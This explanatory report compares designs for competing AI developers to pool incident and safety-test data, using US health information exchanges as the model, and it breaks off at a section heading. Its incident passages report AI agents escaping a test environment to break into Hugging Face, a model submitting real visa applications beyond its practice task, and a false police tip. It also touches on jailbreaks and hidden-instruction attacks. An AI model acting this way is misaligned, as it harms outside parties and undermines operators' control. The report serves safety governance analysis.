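# Central and federated ways for competing AI developers to pool incident and safety test data, and what health information exchanges show

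## What health information exchanges do, and what AI developers would pool

A health information exchange is an organisation or network through which separate care providers, often competitors, share patient records. American hospitals, clinics, laboratories and insurers have been building them since the 1990s. In some exchanges, every member sends copies of its records to one central database, while in others, members keep their own records and answer one another's requests. Competing AI developers face a similar choice. Each has its own safety test results and reports of what went wrong with its models. If they pooled this data, they would probably all learn more than any one of them can alone.

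When a patient arrives at an emergency department unconscious, the doctor can use shared records to find out which drugs she takes and whether another hospital scanned her last week. ONC's *Health Information Exchange*, a guide for clinicians from the federal office for health information technology, gives a similar example, in which a physician who can pull up a medication list or recent imaging decides faster and repeats fewer tests. Patients move between competing hospitals, so every hospital eventually treats people whose records are held by a competitor.

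Hospitals hold back data mostly for commercial reasons. *Strategies for Creating Successful Local Health Information Infrastructure Initiatives* (Lorenzi, 2003) points out that hospitals compete for patients and value their information because it drives their business. *Query-Based Exchange* (Morris, Afzal and colleagues, 2012) examines exchanges that had closed or merged into stronger ones. It found that hospitals and doctors generally agreed that access to other providers' data was clinically valuable, but often gave the exchange neither data nor money.

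### From community networks to a national one

The first wave of community health data networks probably began in 1990, when the John A. Hartford Foundation started a programme to collect health data community by community. An electronic network would carry transactions between local health businesses and copy selected data to a central database. Investment in these networks peaked between 1993 and 1996, when most American cities had at least one under way. By 2000 nearly all had failed. Lorenzi says that members suspected one hospital or software vendor was in charge, nobody had settled who owned the data, and some members put in more than they expected to get out. The plan to pool data in one database worsened the dispute over control, and several networks did better by leaving the data where they were. CHIME and eHealth Initiative's *The HIE Guide for CIOs* (2011) attributes the failures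 to high costs, proprietary networks and competitors who would not cooperate. High costs and uncooperative competitors can cause a network of any design to fail, so the central database does not fully explain the failures.

Regional health information organisations followed in the 2000s. They relied on grants at first and were supposed to move on to fees from providers and insurers, according to *Sustainable health information exchanges*. They also had to work out which records belonged to the same person, because Americans have resisted a universal patient identifier. One of them, in Santa Barbara County, began in 1998 with a $10 million grant, and Lorenzi cited it in 2003 as one of two promising examples. It shut down eight years after its launch. CHCF's *A Timeline of Health Data Exchange in California* lists repeated delays, unclear value to users and no lasting source of income. By then,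 people in the field were openly debating whether to leave data with the institutions responsible for the patients or keep uniform records in one store. Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, presented the case for each.

In 2009 Congress provided $564 million for health information exchange. All 56 states and territories took part in the programme, which ran from 2010 to 2014. *Evaluation of the State HIE Cooperative Agreement Program* (Dullabh, Parashuram and colleagues, 2016) reports that queries for patient records more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2013, though a few states accounted for much of the growth. In 2012 only 30 percent of hospitals and 10 percent of outpatient practices were sharing clinical data through an exchange organisation. The evaluators did not attribute the gains to the programme, because other public and private schemes were running at the same time. A survey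 team led by Julia Adler-Milstein counted 11 percent fewer state and community exchanges in 2014 than in 2012, according to the University of Michigan's *Promise of shared patient data uncertain*.

Hospitals now share records through several overlapping routes, including regional exchanges, national networks and networks run by the companies that sell record software. Since late 2023 they have also had TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement), a federal set of common rules that connects existing networks. GovCIO Media & Research (2026) reports that 10 million records had been exchanged through TEFCA by January 2025 and 500 million by February 2026. The federal health department, HHS (2026), announced the billionth in June, and Pennic (2026), in *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*, reported that the veterans' and military health systems joined in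 November. These figures count records sent, whether or not a doctor opens them. The share of hospitals that at least sometimes find, send, receive and integrate outside records rose from 23 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2023, according to *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*. Abernethy, Afsar and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a National Health Digital and Data Architecture*, still find the country's health data fragmented.

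### Four designs

In a **central repository**, participants (the organisations that contribute or query data) send copies of their data to one database run by one body. Queries go to that database, so the organisation that first recorded the data need not be involved.

In a **federated query** design, each participant stores and controls its own records and uses its own system to answer other participants' requests for them.

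A **hybrid** system stores some data or an index centrally and leaves the rest with participants. The index is often a record locator, which lists who has records on a subject but doesn't contain the records themselves. *IHE cross-enterprise document sharing for imaging* describes a technical standard for sharing medical images that works this way. A central registry keeps a description and an address for every document, while the documents stay in separate repositories. Esmaeilzadeh (2022), in *Benefits and concerns associated with blockchain-based health information exchange (HIE)*, counts an exchange with central record location as federated, but "hybrid" describes it better because everyone depends on the central index.

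In **distributed analysis**, each participant receives a question, runs it on its own data, and sends back only the answer, such as a count or an average. A federated query returns the records themselves. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in *Decentralizing the Analysis of Health Data* (2012) that methods like distributed analysis could serve most research on health data with less risk to privacy than another central database.

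Only the central repository has to keep full records in one place, but any of the four may have a hub, meaning a body or system that all participants depend on. For example, somebody has to admit members even when no data are stored centrally.

Choosing where to store data also leaves open who controls them. Custody, the physical and legal responsibility for holding data, is separate from the right to decide their use and from access, the ability to see them. New Hampshire's database of insurance claims, which CDT examined, divided these among different parties. Insurers had to submit their claims. A contractor received the claims, checked them and loaded them into the state's data warehouse, but state rules barred it from releasing patients' direct identifiers. For one class of detailed data, a committee approved or refused researchers' requests. An approved researcher got access for one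 project and then had to return or destroy the data.

### What AI developers hold

An AI developer's incident reports describe events in which a system caused harm, was misused, or crossed a limit the developer had set. A coding assistant deleting a customer's database is an incident, but if a permission check blocks the command, it is a near miss. Near misses are worth recording because they reveal the same fault without the damage. Developers can easily keep them quiet, because often nobody outside the company knows they happened.

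Evaluation results come from deliberate tests of a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards. A usable result includes the test conditions, because the score can change a lot depending on how many attempts the model had, whether it had web access and whether its safeguards were on. Each result is based on test materials, which are the prompts testers typed and the transcripts of everything the model wrote and did in reply. Developers already share some of this information with one another through industry bodies, but they keep most of it in-house.

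Pooling data could expose trade secrets, and evaluation results contain the most of them. Rivals can learn from an unreleased model's score how strong the model is and perhaps how soon it will ship. The test conditions can reveal more than the score, because a full account of how a safeguard failed also shows how the safeguard works.

Incident reports raise a different problem because they often quote users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products, and the passage that explains an incident may also identify the person. Deleting the name may not prevent this if the story is unusual enough.

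Incident reports also create legal risk. If a developer reports that its model behaved dangerously in March and the same behaviour injures somebody in June, the report is evidence that the developer knew about the danger. Near misses are the hardest case, because writing one up creates a record of a danger that plaintiffs and regulators would not otherwise have heard of. Sending the report to five competitors gives lawyers five more places to look for it.

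Test materials are also useful to attackers. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may work on another company's model with little or no change. A leak can therefore harm people who never dealt with the developer that lost the file, whereas a stolen medical record mainly harms the patient it describes. Leaks can also spoil a test without any attacker. If the test questions end up in a later model's training data, a good score may only mean that the model has seen the answers.

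### One patient's record, or a pattern across many

A doctor who queries an exchange usually wants one person's record immediately. AI developers mostly want to know whether others have seen a kind of failure, how often, and what fixed it. The closer medical parallel is what health researchers call secondary use, which means using data for something other than the purpose it was first collected for, such as disease surveillance or population-wide research. Exchanges do support some secondary use. In a national survey, 66 of them, or 86 percent, had an electronic link to at least one public health agency, according to *Public Health Data Exchange Through Health Information Exchange Organizations*. But the need to look up single patients has shaped much of their technology, and much of their experience is with problems that AI developers would not have.

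Health information exchanges and pools of AI reports both have to match records. An exchange can use a name and date of birth to establish that two records belong to the same patient, whereas a pool of AI reports must establish that two accounts describe the same fault, even though engineers at different companies may use different terms for it. Speed matters less for the AI pool, since a search for patterns can usually wait a week, which leaves room for slower designs that protect the data more.

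Missing data also causes different problems in the two systems. A patient can die because one record is missing from a health information exchange. AI developers would pool reports to find patterns, which still show up if a few reports are missing at random but can disappear if every developer leaves out its most embarrassing ones.

Like emergency room doctors, AI developers sometimes need information quickly. A developer under attack may want to know within the hour whether anyone else has seen the same prompt. But demand for sharing is probably weaker overall among AI developers than among hospitals. Hospitals treat the same patients, so they have an ongoing reason to want each other's records. One developer's report helps another only if their models or attackers have something in common.

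### Six developers, A to F

In an invented case for comparing the designs, six competing AI developers, A to F, each hold 100 near-miss reports. Each has also run the same agreed test on its own models, under the same conditions, and has its own result. Developer A notices an odd fault in one of its reports and wants to know whether the others have seen it.

| Design | What the developers hand over in advance | What A gets when it asks |
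|---|---|---|
| Central repository | Copies of all 600 reports and all six test results | Matching reports, from the database |
| Federated query | No reports or results | Matching reports, from each of B to F that answers |
| Hybrid (with a central index) | An index entry for each report, such as its date, type of fault and holder | A list of who holds matching reports, then the reports from those developers |
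| Distributed analysis | No reports or results | A number from each of B to F, or one total |

A simple calculation shows why this would be worthwhile for A. If the fault accounts for 1 percent of near misses at every developer, and each report is an independent draw, the chance that a developer with 100 reports has seen it at most once is 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 74 percent. Most of the six developers would have no report of the fault, or a single strange one that is easy to dismiss. Across all 600 reports, the expected number of cases is six, and the chance of finding no more than one is below 2 percent.

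That calculation assumes that the fault is equally common everywhere, which it may not be, and that someone can recognise it in each report. If B filed its case under "tool misuse" and C called the same thing a permissions error, A's search would miss both cases even if they were in the pool.

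## How AI developers share incidents and test results now

As far as public documents show, no real AI developer can run the search that A wanted to run. The closest equivalent is an agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Other groups of companies have drafted or planned two more schemes, called SAFE and SAFA. Governments have also set up reporting channels, but these mostly carry reports from one company to one authority, and little of the information reaches competitors.

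### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted ways for companies and governments to share safety information. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation, in which the Forum worked with members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. During that year it also tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) published by Anthropic and threat reports published by OpenAI.

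The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to get into a model or tamper with it, including who might be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

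The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six members. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

Each member decides for itself whether to share an item with other members. The Forum has not said publicly where shared material is stored, whether its own staff keep a copy, or whether every member gets every item. There are two hints. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, lists "jailbreak repositories" among the things members had shared, and the May brief mentions plans to host and distribute safety tools. A jailbreak repository could be a file that one company sent to the others, or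 a database that all six companies can search, which would make the arrangement a central repository in the sense used here. Nobody outside the Forum can tell which of the four designs the arrangement resembles, if any.

It is also hard to judge how well the agreement works. In the progress update, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had shared all three kinds of information and used it to make their models safer. The Forum used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. In May it called the first year's results promising. But neither document gives a count of items shared, a breakdown by member, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. Health networks do publish how many records they move, although that number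 is a poor measure of benefit.

The three categories, flaws, attackers and abilities, also fit some safety data better than others. The Forum's examples of flaws all involve somebody attacking a model. If a coding assistant deleted a customer's database by mistake, that could perhaps count as a flaw in the model's intended working. But the Forum describes the agreement as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety, so a member would have good grounds for not sharing the accident.

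### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything specific has gone wrong, in which everyone both gives and receives information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. It usually goes one way, and a law or an agreement usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and recovering from an ongoing incident, which falls mainly to the developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff.

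The Forum mainly worries that a badly designed reporting rule could ruin voluntary sharing. Companies will tell each other less about problems if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report them. The Forum also argues that many near misses belong in voluntary channels, because a regulator that receives every anomaly will struggle to find the serious ones. It warns against deadlines so short that a company has to explain an incident before it knows the cause.

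These are reasonable points, though they come from a body whose members would have to file the reports. But a voluntary channel contains only what each company chooses to report, and companies are most likely to leave out their most embarrassing near misses.

### SAFE: a draft exchange for incidents

A mostly different group of companies has drafted a scheme that would combine sharing, reporting and parts of response. In the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (4 August 2026), participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance ask for public comments on the scheme, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. They modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects voluntary, confidential reports of flight incidents.

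According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system gets into somebody else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there. Some near misses would count too. It would make no difference that the operator thought the agent was working in a simulation. Cybersecurity Dive adds a deadline for telling customers, which gives this timetable:

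| When | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| Within 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE an initial report, in confidence |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual account, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| Within 90 days | Give an update on the repairs |

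The confidential reports would go to one body, as in a central repository, but the raw evidence might not. Members would have to preserve prompts, logs of the agent's actions, and its permissions and credentials, but the published descriptions don't make clear when SAFE's analysts would see them. If the evidence stayed with members and analysts fetched it case by case, SAFE would be a hybrid of the central and federated models. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, and told Axios that security experts could recommend better controls if they had access to those recorders after an accident. His comments suggest the drafters want analysts to see at least some of the evidence.

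A doctor can query a health information exchange and read the record, but SAFE's members would get back only what its analysts publish. The analysts would read the reports, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations, tests and detection rules. In the invented case of six developers, A would send in its odd report. If the analysts noticed that B and C had sent something similar, A would eventually learn about the pattern, but it couldn't search the reports itself. This protects contributors, because A never sees B's report. It also makes the scheme depend on how quickly the analysts work and how well they recognise the same fault under different names.

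Public accounts of the draft date from August 2026, when it was still open for comment. The draft offered companies no legal protection for what they reported. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the proposal. The companies whose reports would matter most may also not be taking part. The alliance has more than 120 members, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them.

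### SAFA: a planned standards body

OpenAI and Anthropic have been working with Google on a different body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan, who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

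Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says SAFA would write rules for how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors are certified. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has yet explained how SAFA would enforce its standards.

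SAFA has no path for sharing data so far. A body can write the rules for incident reports without receiving any, much as a standards institute can define a medical record format without holding patients' records. SAFA would become a data hub only if it collected the reports or tested models itself. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of a story in The Information, says that the working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubt that the centre has the resources. The summary also says that the organisers don't expect Meta and many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under SAFA's standards later. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so if the plan goes ahead in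 this form, two of the largest industry bodies will cover different sets of companies.

### Singapore's proposal

At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a pilot for sharing AI incident reports between countries. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then try out ways of collecting and exchanging it securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his reasoning. Most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but the businesses and governments that use the models also run into failures and near misses. Many of those wouldn't trigger any existing duty to report.

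Users as well as developers would therefore report to a national government, which would share the reports with other governments. Wong didn't say whether each country would keep its own reports and answer requests, which would be a federated query design, or whether all countries would feed one database. It's also unclear whether developers would see what governments exchanged. Unlike in most of the industry schemes, a hospital or bank could report a failure itself, so the developer's reluctance to report it would matter less.

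### Reporting to governments

Several governments already require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office keeps the reports and may share them with other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

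New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on California's law but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

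All three laws resemble a central repository in that one authority receives a copy of every report, but the companies that contribute can't query it. In California, competing developers will see an annual summary with the names removed. The summary may show which kinds of incident are becoming more common, but it will probably come too late and have too little detail to help an engineer find out whether a fault has appeared elsewhere.

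The American federal government is still building its channel for AI incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's steps in October. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day later, the federal standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued voluntary guidance, which Hoefer says creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three.

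NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes ten practices, from preparing controls to reporting what happened. It defines a *control incident* as one in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the policies, controls or security measures the operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is a case where no control incident happened but there was a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance doesn't treat an agent's actions as the main cause of a control incident if an attacker directed them, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read.

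The agencies' thinking changed between May and October. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, proposed two classes: attacks on AI systems, and cases where misuse or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. An agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage would have fitted neither class, but it counts under the October definitions.

If an attacker hides an instruction in a document and an agent that reads it sends customers' data to a stranger, the Forum would class this as a vulnerability. On the May slides it is an attack on AI, and under the October guidance it isn't primarily a control incident. It would probably still be reportable under SAFE, because the agent breached confidential information. Anyone who later tried to combine the four sets of records would have the same problem as A, whose search missed B's and C's cases because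 they used different labels. Agreeing on shared categories, as Wong suggested, would help wherever the data are stored.

Anthropic's disclosures in October show another gap. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, doesn't limit how long a company takes to notice an incident, and it could even give the company a small reason not to look too hard. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications over the summer. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. They objected to the delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

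The three reporting practices in the October guidance are for informing affected parties, government and the public. None has a heading for telling other developers, although a public account would reach them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice of the report on the May workshop, still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

### Test results

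Developers have fewer ways to share test results with one another. The main standing route between competitors is the Forum's "capabilities of concern" category, which a member could use to warn the others that models have gained a dangerous capability. But nothing the Forum has published indicates that members also exchange scores from the same test run under the same conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but that was one exercise between two companies.

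Other results go to the public or to the state. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but competitors cannot read these. Summaries of either kind rarely describe the test conditions in enough detail for another company to compare the results with its own.

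If SAFA ended up running tests, it could help with this by giving every member's model the same test. That would produce comparable results, whereas now it would be collecting results that each company had produced in its own way. SAFA would then hold the most commercially sensitive information of any channel described here. If it tested models before release, that information would include the strength of models that nobody outside their developers had seen.

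### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 shows which of these channels respond to a breach. During a security test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agents hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face. Because the agents gained unauthorised access to an outside company, this was an actual breach rather than a near miss.

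| Channel | Status in July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | State officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold |
| EU AI Act | In force | OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in effect | No duty to report |
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | OpenAI could share details with five other companies, but didn't have to |
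| SAFE | Not yet published | The draft would cover it, for companies that join |
| Federal practices | Not yet published | It appears to fit the later definition of a control incident; reporting is voluntary |

The response in California follows from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents breaking into a company during a test without hurting anyone can easily fall outside all of these categories.

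OpenAI did notify the EU, the only compulsory channel that received a report. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The channel therefore had no built-in way to pass the lesson on to other companies.

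The Forum's channel could have carried that lesson to OpenAI's main competitors. The Forum's public accounts predate the breach, so they don't show whether it did. But Hugging Face isn't a member, and neither are most of the companies that a stray agent might break into. Members must build frontier models. The closest equivalent in health care would be an exchange that let hospitals warn one another about a faulty device but gave them no way to warn the patients who had it fitted.

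SAFE would have had the reverse problem. Hugging Face helped draft it and would presumably have reported the breach as a victim. OpenAI, which held the logs that would explain why its agents left the test, doesn't belong to the alliance behind SAFE. Without OpenAI's account, SAFE would have recorded what the agents did to Hugging Face but little about why.

Most news of recent AI incidents came out through voluntary disclosure. GovAI notes that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that agents had broken into. OpenAI has since made its disclosures more regular. On 16 September it announced a framework for tracking, investigating and publishing cases in which its models behave in ways it didn't intend, and released six reports, according to AsiaOne. Competitors can read these reports, but OpenAI decides what to include, and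 other developers don't have to use the same format.

GovAI recommends seven changes. Governments should require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face breach began. Independent investigators should examine serious cases. To make that possible, developers should have to preserve specified data, and there should be more reliable ways to tell which agent did what. GovAI also wants governments to try out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, someone should check that they do it, and the lessons should be shared with the whole industry.

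Only the last of these would send competitors anything, and that would be lessons, which are closer to SAFE's recommendations than to a searchable pool of reports. The other six would mostly improve the information an authority holds. They still matter to a pool, because under any design, developers can't share reports that nobody wrote or evidence that somebody deleted.

GovAI wants near-miss reports to be compulsory, while the Forum thinks that voluntary channels suit near misses better and that broad duties would flood regulators with unimportant reports. The July breach partly supports GovAI, because a real intrusion at a well-known company did not trigger California's law, and a threshold that misses such an intrusion will also miss the close calls that come before it. But the breach doesn't resolve the Forum's concern about volume. The six invented developers had 600 near misses between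 them, which a small team could read in a few weeks. A real developer's agents may run millions of tasks, and if every blocked command counted as a near miss, no office could read all the reports. Because the federal definition depends on "reasonably foreseeable" risk, companies have a lot of room to decide how many of these events count.

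## How a central repository works

The Indiana Network for Patient Care is one of the oldest central repositories in American health care. The Regenstrief Institute, a medical research centre in Indianapolis, began building it in 1994, and a non-profit, the Indiana Health Information Exchange (IHIE), now runs it. IHIE (2026) reports connections to more than 123 hospitals and 19,000 medical practices, and over 16 billion pieces of clinical data on more than 20 million patients.

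Maine's exchange, HealthInfoNet, is smaller but reaches every acute hospital in the state. Its chief executive, Shaun Alfreds, told legislators in *Testimony In Support of LD 2154* (2026) that it holds records on 2.2 million people, including some from other states. He said over 9,000 clinicians use it to open the records of more than 250,000 Maine residents every month.

### From the laboratory to the doctor's screen

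Suppose a patient has a blood test at one Indianapolis hospital and goes to another hospital's emergency department a week later. Her result reaches the doctor there in five steps.

First, when the laboratory finishes the test, its computer automatically sends the result to the network as a message in HL7, a standard format with separate fields for the name of the test, the value, the unit and the normal range. McDonald, Overhage and colleagues (2005) report in *The Indiana Network For Patient Care* that 92 computer systems at eight institutions sent more than 84 million of these messages in 2004.

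Each hospital has its own codes for its tests, so staff at the centre next map each local code to LOINC, a shared dictionary of tests and measurements. Regenstrief created LOINC because the existing medical vocabularies covered too few laboratory tests. A large laboratory runs 2,000 to 4,000 distinct tests, often with short and ambiguous names, and mapping them all took one person six to twelve months. Mapping the most widely sold system for heart tracings took a few days. Some laboratories also put the unit, the normal range and even their street address in the field meant only for the value. A doctor can read such an entry, but software can't plot it or compare it with earlier results.

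The third step is matching, in which software decides which person the result belongs to. The fourth is storage.

Retrieval is the last step. When the patient checks in at the second hospital, its registration system sends the network a message that opens her record to the doctors there. They see results from every hospital in one view, with a footnote naming the source of each. Finding the right item can still be slow. *Evolution of clinical Health Information Exchanges to population health resources* (Williams, Rahurkar et al., 2025) describes an app that pulls out the records relevant to a complaint such as chest pain. In a laboratory experiment, the app cut the search from 50 clicks to six and from three minutes to ten seconds.

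### Separate stores in one system

In Indiana, the central system stores each institution's data in its own files, which all use the same structure, dictionary and software. Zafar and Dixon (2007), in *Pulling Back the Covers*, call these files "federated vaults" and say that the separation gives participants peace of mind. Despite the name, this is a central repository, because one organisation runs all the vaults and answers every query.

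Keeping each hospital's data in a separate vault lets the centre trace every result to its source, and should let it correct or withdraw one hospital's data without affecting anyone else's. But the separation is a weaker protection than it sounds, because whoever administers the central system can presumably reach every vault and compare hospitals. McDonald and colleagues describe an Indiana agreement that bans research comparing institutions or providers, even with the names removed, unless the parties involved specifically approve it.

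HealthInfoNet, Maine's exchange, merges its data more fully. It standardises the data it receives and organises them by patient, creating what Alfreds (2021), in *Maine's Health Information Exchange*, calls a single statewide record. This record is valuable because many patients in Maine use facilities outside a single organisation's network. Alfreds reports that 61 percent had done so in the previous year. Patients can have their general medical data removed from the whole exchange but not from part of it.

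Maine also made a different choice about comparing providers. HealthInfoNet's *Our Company* describes its 2008 trial as the first time that unaffiliated providers in the state agreed to share clinical data systematically to improve care rather than to compete. Eight years later, *Overview of HealthInfoNet* (Culver, 2016) presented dashboards of market share, including one in which a selected hospital had 81 percent of a county's orthopaedic surgery. Indiana's repository also holds the kind of data needed for such a dashboard. AI developers would probably insist on Indiana's rule, since most of them would fear that a pool could be used to chart near misses by company.

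### Deciding whose record it is

Matching patient records is hard because Americans have no universal patient number, and the same woman may be Katherine at one hospital and Kathy at another. In 2005, the Indiana registry had 4.7 million entries, including 1.7 million duplicates that the network had linked. At the time, the network used fixed rules, treating two records as a match when certain fields agreed.

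A more flexible method comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. It gives each field a weight based on two probabilities:

- **m** is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors.
- **u** is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. For sex it is about one half, and for a full date of birth it is tiny.

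If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u). If it disagrees, its weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

If a field has m = 0.9 and u = 0.01, agreement is 90 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one, which gives a weight of log₂ 90, or about +6.5. Disagreement has a probability of 0.1 for a true pair and 0.99 for a false one. That ratio is about 0.1, so the weight is about −3.3. Each positive point doubles the odds that the records belong together, and each negative point halves them. The software adds up the weights and declares a match if the total passes a threshold.

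The threshold has to be high because nearly all possible pairs of records are false matches. Grannis, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching*, used 47 million registrations from Indiana, which form about 1.1 quadrillion pairs. The better of their two algorithms found 159 million matches, so a random pair has about a one in seven million chance of being a match. A pair needs 22.7 points to reach even odds. Four agreeing fields at +6.5 each give 26 points, or odds of roughly nine to one in favour. If a fifth field disagrees, the total drops to 22.7 and the odds are even again.

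Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. This assumption fails for members of the same family. Twins, for example, share a surname, a birth date, an address and often a telephone number, so their records score far higher than those of two strangers would.

The software first filters for pairs of records that share details, such as a birth date and a postcode, and scores only those rather than all quadrillion possible pairs. Grannis and colleagues used five such filters, which left 324 million pairs. If two records belong to the same person but fail every filter, the software never compares them.

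To measure the errors, the team had people judge 30,000 pairs by hand. Two reviewers looked at each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The team then compared a traditional weighted algorithm with a "referential" one, which also uses outside data such as credit files to find people's old names and addresses.

| | Traditional | Referential |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true matches found | 63.7% | 93.5% |
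| Share of declared matches that were right | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Separate patients found in 47 million registrations | 20.7 million | 15.1 million |

The traditional algorithm would probably have done better if the team had tuned it to Indiana's data, as its users normally do. Both algorithms missed true matches but almost never linked records from two different people. For a hospital, missing a match is safer than making a wrong one, because a wrong link can put someone else's allergies in a patient's chart, while a missed link leaves the doctor with about the same information she would have had without the exchange.

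In the last row, the two algorithms' counts of people in the same data differ by more than five million, so an exchange's patient count depends partly on its matching software.

Matching errors are more common for some groups than others. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Fellegi–Sunter method on four sets of Indiana data. The method found between 70 and 97 percent of true matches, depending on the age group and dataset. It did worse where fields were missing or in conflict, and worse on newborn screening records than on the network's main data. Newborns are hard to match because they have few identifiers, and a hospital may register one as "Baby Boy".

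### What the central copy makes possible

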